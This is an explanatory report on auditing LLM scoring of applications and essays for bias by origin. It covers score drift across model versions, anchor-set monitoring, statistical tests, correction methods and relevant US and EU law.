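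Of the 4,600 ratings, 77% were "Leaning Hire". A model that rates nearly every answer the same can get a low intraclass correlation even if its ratings rarely change, because the ratings differ so little between answers. The cheaper models had up to 50 repeats per condition, while the flagship models had ten, so the cheaper models had more chances to give an inconsistent rating.

Random variation in scores doesn't favour any origin if it affects every group equally, but an auditor should check whether it does. Suppose two groups both average 5 out of 10 on repeated scoring and the cut-off is 6. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for one group's scores and 1.0 for the other's, about 2% of the first group and 16% of the second will pass. This gap comes entirely from how consistently the model scores each group.

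An LLM's performance can also vary with the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) had a fixed version of GPT-4o solve the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months (*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*). Its average accuracy showed no long-term trend, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variation between time points. Together, these rhythms moved accuracy by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that providers save computing power when demand is high, but they didn't test this.

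The model was solving a single problem rather than scoring people. Still, applications from different countries tend to arrive at different hours. If a system scores each application on arrival and its scores vary with the time of day, a gap by origin could appear even if the model doesn't respond to origin. Scoring all applications in one batch, in random order, would prevent this.

Newer models also fluctuate. *GardenBench* (2026), which runs the same tasks daily, found small day-to-day changes for every model over two weeks, but no consistent rise or fall. The changes were larger for DeepSeek V4 than for Claude Opus 5.

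### The same items, scored by a new version

The most thorough test of version changes in essay scoring is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026). It used twelve models from four providers to score 2,377 essays: 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and 1,400 English essays by American school students. Each model scored every essay at least three times, except for one model that was withdrawn before scoring the English essays. The study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

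The models differed most in severity, meaning how harshly they marked relative to human graders. On ENEM's 1,000-point scale, their average scores ranged from 189 points below the human scores (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 30 points above (Llama 3.3 70B). Yet all twelve models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant difference in marks doesn't change the correlation, so an organisation that chose its model by correlation alone could lower everyone's marks without noticing.

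Five pairs of models let Sunkavalli measure what happens when a newer version takes over:

| Change of version | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

To see how large a change chance could produce, Sunkavalli randomly flipped the signs of the differences between versions many times. All five changes were larger than chance would plausibly explain, even after adjusting for the five comparisons. The changes also followed no pattern, as Sonnet's scores rose with one update and fell sharply with the next. A university that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two admission rounds would have seen scores fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, with no change in the applicants.

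All the models ran on one commercial platform, so a change might come partly from the platform's software and not from the model itself.

One scoring run was enough to meet a common standard of reproducibility for nine of the models, and two runs were enough for the rest. But on three of the four sets of English essays, which two trained people had graded, even the best model's three-run average was further from one person's score than the other person's score was. Repeating the scoring doesn't correct a consistent error, so if a model marks 100 points too low, the average of 50 runs will also be about 100 points too low.

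For four of the five version changes, scoring the same 20 essays with both versions and comparing the pairs gave at least an 86% chance of detection. The 19-point change in Opus needed about 100 essays. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay flat while severity moved. Tracking agreement can therefore also warn of a change, but it takes more essays and doesn't show whether marks went up or down.

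Twenty essays are far too few to monitor a score gap between writers of different origins. Suppose the difference between two versions' scores for the same essay has a standard deviation of 70 points, which is within the range Sunkavalli found. An auditor would then need about 190 essays from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point change in the gap between them. Sunkavalli couldn't look for such changes because neither essay collection includes information about the writers' backgrounds.

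A new model version can also change how people rank. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested three open models, which let them rule out hidden changes by a provider. They had old and new versions of each model score research proposals derived from machine learning conference submissions. The new versions replaced 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, depending on the model. Some of this turnover was random, but it was 12 to 35 percentage points higher than when the same version rescored the proposals.

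Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a different and relevant justification for each. When nearly everyone gets the same score, the groups' scores can hardly differ, so Cramér's V is likely to fall. An auditor who tracked only V might mistake this failure for an improvement, and should therefore also check how many people are in each band.

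### How a gap can move while the average stays put

A small average change between model versions can hide larger changes for weak and strong proposals. With Gemma, the third model Zhang and Yang tested, version 4 scored the main pool of proposals 0.11 standard deviations lower on average than version 3, a difference that chance could explain. But it scored weak proposals 0.80 lower, middling ones 0.20 higher and strong ones 0.43 higher.

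Suppose a version change had the same effect on work of the same quality in two equally large groups of applicants. In group A, 20% of the work is weak, 20% middling and 60% strong. In group B, 60% is weak, 20% middling and 20% strong. Group A's average rises by 0.14 standard deviations and group B's falls by 0.35. The overall average falls by only 0.11, while the gap between the groups widens by 0.49.

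Gemma 4's wider gap could reflect more accurate scoring rather than bias, because Gemma 4 was also much better than Gemma 3 at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. To check, the auditor would compare each version's scores with human scores for the same work within each group.

A change that affects only a small group is easy to miss in the overall average. If foreign applicants make up 5% of the pool and a new version takes two points off each of their scores, the average falls by only 0.1. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found the same problem in simulated monitoring of chatbot answers. When quality fell slightly on just one topic, a monitor that combined all the topics never detected the drop, while one that tested each topic separately did, at the same cost. For an origin audit, this means tracking each group's scores separately.

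### Gaps that shrank and then returned

The persona audit by Cao and colleagues offers mixed evidence on whether newer models are fairer. They repeatedly asked each of twelve models to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles" until they had 10,000 invented people per model. They then measured how strongly name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation were each associated with social class, education, occupation and main interest.

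The 16 tables have different shapes, so to compare them the researchers rescaled V so that 1 marks the cut-off for a large effect in each table. For example, if the smaller of a table's two dimensions has four categories, a raw V of 0.29 becomes 1.

| Model | Average of all 16 pairs | Ethnicity and occupation | Ethnicity and education |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
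| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 1.37 | 0.91 |

The associations weakened from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, but by GPT-5 they were stronger on average than in GPT-3.5. The rescaling probably didn't create this pattern, because the researchers sorted every model's answers into the same categories. The sorting itself could have had some effect, though, since it reduced GPT-5's 1,128 different descriptions of ethnicity and GPT-4o's 57 to the same six categories.

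These figures describe characters the models invented, so they don't show how the models score real people. A model that often makes its characters of one ethnicity engineers may still score real engineers evenly. But the figures do give a reason not to assume that a scoring gap that closed in one release will stay closed in the next. Political leaning changed in yet another way. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) found that newer GPT models gave less left-leaning answers to political questionnaires than older ones.

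### Pinning the version

Many providers offer a model under both a general name and a dated one. The general name can switch to a new version without notice, while the dated one should always refer to the same version. Using the dated name, called pinning, removes the most obvious cause of sudden changes. Aksoy and colleagues make pinning the first step of their method for tracking bias.

Pinning a model version does not prevent all variation, since Tschisgale and Wulff had pinned their model when they found the daily rhythm. Providers also retire old versions, sometimes in the middle of a project. Sunkavalli had every model score the same twelve "canary" essays at three points in the study to reveal any change in its behaviour. At one of these checks, Claude Sonnet 4 refused all twelve because its provider had restricted access to it. An organisation that loses access to a version has to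 switch even if it hasn't tested the new one, so it is safer to test a replacement while the old version still works.

### Building an anchor set

An anchor set, a larger version of the same idea, is a fixed collection of items that the system rescores on a schedule. New applicants can't affect it, so if the anchors' scores change by more than random variation explains, the model, the prompt or something else in the scoring system has changed. Li uses anchors that people have already scored, which also lets the auditor tell whether a change brought the model closer to the human scores or further away.

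The anchors should be real past applications, with enough from every origin group and plenty near the cut-off. Specially written examples can overstate or understate a difference in strictness. In Zhang and Yang's study, an anchor set that included deliberately sound and flawed proposals made Gemma 4 look 0.30 standard deviations stricter, compared with 0.11 on the main pool. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, but 0.73 stricter on the pool.

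The number of anchors needed depends on the smallest score change that matters. When Li switched the scoring model from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a simulation, scores rose by at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs with 50 anchors and one anchor scored for every 20 new items. It detected the switch in all 60 runs with 200 anchors and one scored for every five new items. On a second collection of texts, the first set-up detected the switch in 4 runs and the second in 50.

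Frequent checking causes false alarms. Li also ran an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every new anchor score, which the paper describes as standard industry practice. The test raised an alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a set of bets that the model has changed. Each bet starts with a stake of one unit, which grows when an anchor's score moves in the predicted direction and shrinks when it doesn't. If nothing has changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 units, which would raise a false alarm, is at most 1%. Each of the five scoring criteria has one bet for each direction, making ten bets, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, no matter how often someone checks.

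### Tracking V by quarter

An auditor who looks only four times a year can manage with simpler tools. Suppose 300 people apply each quarter, from eleven countries, and the system puts them in three bands. Correcting V for chance, as Bergsma proposed, changes the picture:

| Quarter | χ² | Raw V | Corrected V | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 26.5 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
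| 3 | 17.3 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.010 |

After correction, the system's scores show no association with nationality in two of the four quarters, although the raw figures suggest a moderate association in all four.

Suppose a permutation test on the last quarter gives a V of 0.25 or higher in 101 of 9,999 shuffles. The p-value is then (101 + 1) / 10,000 = 0.0102. That would be significant at the usual 5% level, but the auditor has run four quarterly tests. If nationality and score were unrelated all year, the chance of at least one false alarm in four tests would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Dividing the 5% level by four gives a stricter threshold of 0.0125. The result is still significant, but only narrowly, so it makes sense to run 99,999 shuffles for a more precise p-value.

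Monthly checks need a stricter significance level. The *AI Transparency Statement* of PageUp, a recruitment software company, describes monthly audits for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. Twelve tests a year at the 5% level would give an unbiased system a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% level by twelve lowers it to about 0.004, so a p-value of 0.0102 would no longer be significant.

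The fourth quarter's result is evidence of an association in that quarter, but not yet of a change. If the true V had been 0.10 all year, χ² would average 26 with a standard deviation of 8, and about 9% of quarters would have a raw V of 0.25 or more. The chance of at least one such quarter in a year would be about 30%. All four results in the table are therefore compatible with a small, constant association.

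To test directly whether V changed, the auditor can compare two quarters chosen in advance, such as the first and last. The auditor repeatedly shuffles applicants between the two quarters, keeping each person's nationality and score together and the number of applicants from each country in each quarter fixed, then counts how often V rises by at least 0.07, the increase in the example. The auditor should also check which cells contribute most to the association. If applicants from the same two countries had fewer high scores than expected in both the second and fourth quarters, a lasting problem is more likely than if the countries were different each time.

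### Changed model or changed applicants?

Suppose the fourth quarter's association comes mainly from two countries whose applicants had unusually low scores. The university has an anchor set of 220 old statements, 20 from each of the eleven countries, and scores it again with the current system. Here are two possible results, in points out of 18, with the change since the first quarter:

| | Anchors from the two countries | Other anchors | Difference, with 95% interval |
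|---|---|---|---|
| Result 1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 (−0.4 to 0.2) |
| Result 2 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.8 (−1.1 to −0.5) |

(The intervals assume that the change for a single statement has a standard deviation of 1 point.)

Result 2 means the scoring system has changed in a way that hurts applicants from these countries, and the auditor can start looking for the cause in the log of model versions and prompt edits. With result 1, the system probably hasn't changed by more than about half a point, so the explanation is the new applicants or chance.

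Even then, the system may be at fault. The new applicants may have started writing about a subject, or in a style, that the model has always marked down and that the old anchors don't contain. Fresh human grading would show whether their work is in fact weaker. The auditor should add recent applications to the anchor set from time to time and keep the old ones for comparison.

The anchors are worth scoring even when the applicants' gap stays the same. If the system now scores one country's applicants more harshly, but those applicants are stronger this year, the gap can hold steady. If the gap has widened among the anchors but not among the applicants, these two changes may have cancelled out.

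### When nothing changes

A system can pass all of these checks and still be biased. Suppose it has taken 0.3 points off every foreign applicant's score since it went into use. Repeated scores agree, the anchors don't move, and V is about the same each quarter. Each check compares the system with its own past, so none of them detects a penalty that was there from the start.

Li's monitor measures how far the model's scores are from the human scores at the start, uses that distance as its baseline, and raises an alarm only if the distance changes. By design, it can't detect a bias that was present at the start and stays constant. A monitor set up this way for the essay scorer in Gayed's study would have included the gap between European and East Asian writers in its baseline, whether or not that gap was bias.

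The auditor can avoid this by measuring the gap itself as well as changes in it. If the model scores foreign anchors 0.3 points lower than domestic anchors with the same human score, the gap needs an explanation however long it has existed. An identity swap on the same anchors would show how much of the gap comes from the stated origin. Repeating both tests whenever the model version or prompt changes would show whether that share has changed.

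## Correcting a gap once it is found

Cramér's V doesn't show which group scored lower. An organisation that knew only V and told its model to be more generous to foreign applicants could therefore widen the gap if those applicants already scored higher.

Past audits don't reliably predict which group a gap will favour. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models on three decision tasks, and all 21 race or ethnicity biases it detected favoured the minority candidate. In the Singapore study by Tan and colleagues, however, Malay and Indian candidates tended to come last.

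V doesn't reveal the cause of a gap either, and a remedy that suits one cause can be useless for another:

| What the audit finds | Likely cause | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| New graders who don't know the writers' origins find the same gap | Real differences in the work | Leave the scores alone, but reconsider what the guide rewards |
| The score changes when only the name or nationality changes | Stated origin | Remove that information |
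| The score rises when an editor corrects the English, although language shouldn't count | Phrasing | Change the scoring guide, or score each criterion separately |
| The score changes with a listed school, journal or language | An indirect clue | Decide whether the clue is relevant, and remove it if not |
| Groups with equal human scores get equal model scores, but too many people fail | A model that is too strict | Recalibrate to human scores |
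| The gap depends on who graded the reference work | Biased human scores | Get better human scores before correcting anything |

### Removing names and other clues

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had 20 LLMs choose between two people for benefits such as a mortgage or a university place. When the files stated each person's ethnicity, the models chose white candidates slightly less often, with a Cramér's V of only 0.035. After Rozado deleted the ethnicity line, selection rates were roughly equal, even though the names remained. Deleting the gender line only reduced the rate at which the models chose women from 56.4% to 54.1%, probably because first names still indicated gender.

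Removing names also does little if the rest of the file contains the same information. Models identified ethnicity from the nameless Singaporean résumés almost perfectly, and so did the 32 volunteers once they had seen every clue. In a further test by Tan and colleagues, résumés differed only in the languages listed. The version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models, even though none of the jobs required a particular language. An employer could delete the language line for jobs like these, but not for a job that requires Mandarin.

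Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, describe a case where anonymising hid ethnicity but not gender. They had LLMs write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles, each under 40 different German and Turkish names. They then deleted the names and personal details, made gendered job titles neutral, and trained a simple classifier to guess the ethnicity and gender of each name from the remaining words. For the three main models, it guessed ethnicity correctly 50% to 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%, and gender 67% to 88% of the time. Gender was easier to guess mainly because the models used the neutral word *Fachkraft* (specialist) more often for women.

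The ethnicity result is only mildly reassuring, because the same profiles appeared under both German and Turkish names, while real applicants from the two groups would also differ in languages, schools and activities. Given the gender result, employers who use one model to summarise applications and another to score them should remove names before the summarising step, since the summary may otherwise contain new clues to gender.

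Anonymising can also hurt the people it is meant to help. In a French experiment that Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon published in 2015, employers who received anonymous CVs became less likely to interview minority candidates. One explanation was that recruiters had made allowances for weaknesses in a CV when they could see the candidate's background. If a model favours minority names, removing names will likewise lower minority candidates' scores. Whatever data the scoring system receives, the organisation should keep the origin labels in a separate file, because nobody can audit the result without them.

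### Telling the model to ignore origin

An instruction not to discriminate is easy to add, and in simple tests it often seems to work. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models the same résumés under different identities, along with one of four warnings against discrimination. When the prompt had little other context, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than two percentage points in the four open models they tested.

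The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from public careers pages. Under the same warnings, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no. Having the models reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

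Reading the models' reasons wouldn't have exposed the problem. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's identity changed, and its reasoning didn't mention race or gender in any of them.

Other studies of prompting are mostly discouraging. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that most debiasing prompts left a model's original pattern of bias almost intact, with a correlation of about 0.96, although two strategies weakened this correlation in Llama 3 8B. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neither asking for an explanation nor adding a statement in favour of diversity consistently reduced gender bias in hiring. In the Singapore study, asking for a short explanation slightly increased the average disparity between groups, though chance could explain the change.

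The two models in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* penalised non-native phrasing in essays despite an instruction not to. The study used no prompts without that instruction, though, so the instruction may still have reduced the penalty.

Instructions may work better when they describe a specific mistake. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), describing the bias in the prompt raised Gemma 4 26B's accuracy from 51% to 75% on tests of authority bias, the tendency to favour answers that appeal to an authority. Having the model criticise its own first judgment raised accuracy from 76% to 92% on tests of bias towards long answers. These tests didn't involve origin, so an auditor would have to check whether the same methods reduce a penalty for a foreign name.

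A strict instruction can also make a model less discerning. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) gave models increasingly strict instructions not to favour answers just because they had citations. The commercial models stopped doing so, mostly by declaring more ties. They still recognised clear errors at least 93% of the time. The risk was that they would miss smaller differences, such as when both answers were correct but one had more complete reasoning. Admissions and hiring involve many close cases, so an instruction that removes a gap by giving nearly everyone the same score would make the system useless.

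### Changing the scoring guide

If a grant competition is meant to reward ideas but its guide gives points for "clear, polished writing", the model is following the guide when it marks down foreign phrasing. The organisation can replace that criterion with one about content, such as whether the proposal states a question and a method for answering it. Purdue could reward students for making good use of the opportunities they had, rather than for looking beyond their own institution. Both changes alter what the score measures, so the people who run the programme need to decide whether to make them.

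Rewording a scoring guide can have unintended effects. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the guides, the models' order from most lenient to harshest hardly changed for the Portuguese essays (rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably for the English ones (0.56). Adding pages of detail may not help either. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) suggests that long guides give a model several competing constraints.

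Another option is to score each criterion in a separate request. When a model gives all the marks together, its general impression of an essay can influence every mark. Separate requests roughly halved this effect in Sunkavalli's test of the cheaper models. Scoring the criteria separately might also stop awkward English from lowering the mark for initiative, but Sunkavalli could not test this without data on the writers' origins.

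Other parts of the prompt can matter as much as the guide. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models to rate how well jobs suited candidates whose profiles stated their race. Non-white candidates got much lower ratings when the advert contained phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" than when it used inclusive language. But the main cause, according to a follow-up experiment, was the explicit demographic label, so deleting the label would probably help more than rewriting the advert.

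### Recalibrating to human scores

To recalibrate a model, the organisation has people score a sample of the work, compares their scores with the model's, and applies the same conversion to everyone's scores. Sunkavalli tried this with 100 essays per model. The simplest conversion added each model's average shortfall to all its scores, which reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points on the 1,000-point scale. A conversion that also stretched or squeezed the scale reduced the error to 154 points.

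The effect on pass and fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite. Recalibration reduced this to 10%, but the share that failed on human scores and passed on the model's rose from 1% to 16%, so the two still disagreed on 26% of essays. Sunkavalli concludes that even after recalibration, none of the models should make such decisions alone.

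Recalibration can correct a model that scores everyone too low, but it doesn't remove a penalty for origin. Adding 50 points to every score leaves the difference between two groups' averages unchanged, and stretching the scale can increase it. In the earlier example with 600 domestic and 600 foreign applicants, the model's score rose by 0.8 points for each point of human score, and it took 0.2 points off for foreign origin. Dividing by 0.8 puts the scores on the human scale but also raises the penalty to 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 points. The overall gap between the groups grows from 0.73 to 0.92 points.

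A single conversion may also fit some essays better than others. Compared with human graders, the models were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two of the four English essay sets, and did the opposite in another. Adding the same number of points to every essay can't fix either pattern.

### Retraining the model or editing its internals

Fine-tuning a model on human scores doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Gayed's model was fine-tuned this way and still scored European writers higher than East Asian ones in the same band. Gayed also cites a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 2,640 TOEFL11 essays. Their model scored all four language groups more leniently than the human raters did, and German speakers most leniently. Fine-tuning can also reproduce any bias in the human scores. An organisation could instead train on pairs of applications that differ only in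 origin and have the same target score, but neither of these studies tried that.

Researchers can also edit a model while it is running. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and used the difference between the averages, after some rescaling, as a "race direction". They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

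v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of activations, u is the race direction with its length set to 1, v·u is v's position along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. Suppose those averages are at 3 and −1, so b is 1. A text at 2.5 and another at −0.5 both move to 1, and the parts of their activations perpendicular to u stay the same. The researchers did the same for gender, in every layer of the model.

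This reduced the racial and gender gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, in a comparison of two historically Black colleges and two mostly white ones. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. Average acceptance rates barely changed in settings that had shown no bias, but these figures don't show whether the edited models still picked the better candidates.

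Karvonen and Marks compared only Black with white candidates and men with women. Nationality would need many more directions and may be harder to isolate. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) searched three small open models for units that respond to race and ethnicity. One unit responded to Chinese surnames, and others to places, languages or cultures. Reversing selected units changed some biased predictions but left substantial effects in place.

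Deleting such information can also remove information needed for accurate scoring. A model that can no longer recognise references to China may be worse at judging a proposal on Chinese history. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) warns that erasing a concept "is not a fairness guarantee", partly because the concept can be closely tied to relevant content.

The results in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) were mixed. For Llama 3.1 8B on Stack Overflow data, one erasure method reduced a gap linked to users' display names from 4.5 to 1.5 points, but a gap by gender grew from 0 to 3.4. The main performance measure fell by almost two points in both cases. These methods also require access to the model's internals, which customers of GPT or Claude don't have.

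### Adding points by group

The most direct way to close a gap is to add points to the lower-scoring group. Suppose a model scores European writers 0.30 points higher than East Asian writers in the same band, as Gayed's did for high-band essays. New graders then score a sample without knowing who wrote what, and find that the European essays really are 0.15 points better:

| | European average | East Asian average | Gap |
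|---|---|---|---|
| New human scores | 4.35 | 4.20 | 0.15 |
| Model's scores | 4.50 | 4.20 | 0.30 |
| Model's scores with 0.30 added for East Asian writers | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Model's scores with 0.15 added for East Asian writers | 4.50 | 4.35 | 0.15 |

Before correction, an East Asian writer got 0.15 points less than a European writer for an essay of the same quality. Adding 0.30 points to East Asian writers' scores makes the two groups' averages equal, but the European writer then gets 0.15 points less for an essay of the same quality. An audit that compared only the averages would pass these over-corrected scores and fail the accurate ones in the last row.

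The right adjustment is also uncertain. If the new graders' estimate of 0.15 points is accurate to within 0.12, the bias could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.27. Adding 0.30 would overcorrect anywhere in that range, while adding 0.15 would be off by at most 0.12.

An adjustment that is right on average can still be wrong for individuals. If the model penalizes East Asian patterns of English, a Korean applicant who grew up speaking English would get the extra points without having been penalized. In American hiring, adjusting scores by group is also generally illegal.

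### Human review and withdrawal

A human reviewer helps only if they are willing to disagree with the model. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025) in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that had racial preferences. Participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. A reviewer who spends twelve seconds on each application, as Purdue's coordinator did on average, has little chance to notice that a statement deserved a higher score. Reviewers should score a random sample before they see the model's marks, and the organisation should check whether their disagreements with the model vary by the applicant's origin.

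Reviewers can also concentrate on cases where changing the stated origin changes the decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a method for finding such decisions, using American census records instead of job applications. Reversing every decision it flagged raised the impact ratio by race from 0.39 to 0.58, still well below the four-fifths threshold. Differences in education and working hours between the groups accounted for the rest of the gap. The paper therefore recommends sending flagged cases to people rather than correcting them automatically. Reviewers would still have to decide whether the remaining gap was justified.

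It makes sense to withdraw a scoring model when no correction works, or when nobody can show that one has worked. Leininger and colleagues recount that Amazon abandoned a screening tool that had learned from past hiring to penalise terms associated with women. But the recruiters who replace such a tool may be biased too, so an organisation should audit their decisions in the same way. It can also withdraw a model from only part of the process. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* suggests limiting automated grading to objective subjects until there are proven remedies for bias in essay scoring.

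### Auditing the corrected system

An organisation that calculates a correction from 200 essays should test it on new essays with new human scores. If it subtracts the gap it measured in the original 200 and tests on them again, the new gap will always be zero, even if the measured gap was partly due to chance. The test should also use the full deployed prompt, since adding a company description was enough to bring back the bias in Karvonen and Marks's experiment.

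The new audit has to check accuracy as well as the gap. Suppose a university tries two corrections on new essays:

| | Original system | Correction 1 | Correction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign minus domestic, at equal human score | −0.30 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Strong applicants who pass, domestic | 82% | 81% | 61% |
| Strong applicants who pass, foreign | 70% | 80% | 61% |

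Correction 2 removes the gap, but it rejects 39% of strong applicants from both groups. Correction 1 is much better, although it leaves a small gap.

A sample that is too small can make a failed correction look successful. Suppose the difference in scores between two versions of the same statement has a standard deviation of 1 point. If the correction has removed the penalty, the auditor needs about 215 new statements, each scored in both versions, to have an 80% chance of showing that any remaining gap is smaller than 0.2 points in either direction.

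The auditor should also check groups that the correction wasn't meant to affect. Gao and colleagues found that models favouring Black names also tended to favour female names, so a change aimed at one preference could easily alter the other. The auditor should also repeat the audit for each new model version. Sunkavalli could remove the 133-point drop between two versions of Claude Sonnet almost exactly on average, using 100 human-scored essays for each version, but a correction based only on the old version would have missed the drop.

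### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has one of the few laws that specifically require a bias audit of hiring software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) says on its page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* that employers and employment agencies can't use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023. In slides for auditors, DCWP explains that the auditor must be independent, so neither the employer nor the tool's developer can do the audit.

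DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) requires audits to calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity category in the federal EEO-1 report on a company's workforce, and each combination of the two. For tools that give scores, audits compare the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss a gap at the real cut-off if the employer interviews only the top 10%.

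New York City's law doesn't require results by nationality or first language. Applicants from India and Japan both count as Asian, and a Polish immigrant falls into the same category as a white New Yorker. An employer could therefore comply without learning about most of the gaps an origin audit looks for. Gibson Dunn's *NYC's Artificial Intelligence Law* points out that the city's guidance also bars employers from inferring demographic information, so they can't fill in missing data by guessing ethnicity from names.

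New York City's law on automated employment decisions does not require employers to fix a gap. According to DCWP's FAQ, an employer can comply with it without acting on what the audit finds. Other discrimination laws still apply. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law* warns that published results could expose employers to lawsuits, and notes that the department refers discrimination claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

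In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city department that enforces the law had found one. The department has since agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

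### Federal law and state rules

Since 1991, the federal Civil Rights Act has prohibited employers from adjusting scores, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If an LLM's score for a CV counts as an employment test, adding 0.15 points for foreign applicants would break this rule even if the adjustment made the scores more accurate. The ban doesn't mention first language, but an employer that adjusted scores by language could face a claim that it was really using national origin. The ban doesn't cover university admissions, where other limits on using race and national origin apply.

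An employer can, for all applicants, remove names, improve the scoring guide or switch models. These changes are safer before real applicants have their results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the results. To justify this, the city needed strong evidence that using the exam would have made it liable for disparate impact.

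In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order didn't repeal the part of the Civil Rights Act that allows disparate-impact claims in employment, so applicants can still bring them in court.

Some states are moving the other way. Illinois has banned discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI in these decisions, according to a review by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

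Rules from California's Civil Rights Council, in effect since October 2025, prohibit automated employment decision systems that discriminate on any ground protected by the state's employment law, including national origin and ancestry. California defines national origin broadly enough to cover names and linguistic characteristics associated with a national group, so a penalty for a foreign-looking name or foreign phrasing could fall under the rules. They don't require an audit, but whether an employer tested for bias and how it responded to the results can count in a discrimination case, so ignoring a known gap could hurt the employer. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years.

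### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats systems for recruitment, university admissions and student assessment as high-risk. Article 10 requires their providers to examine training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and mitigate them. It doesn't prescribe a statistic, such as V, or set a maximum gap.

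Ethnic origin is sensitive data under EU law, so organisations generally need a special legal basis to use it. Article 10 of the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and record why they needed it. Nationality and first language aren't on the list of sensitive data, but they can sometimes reveal ethnic origin.

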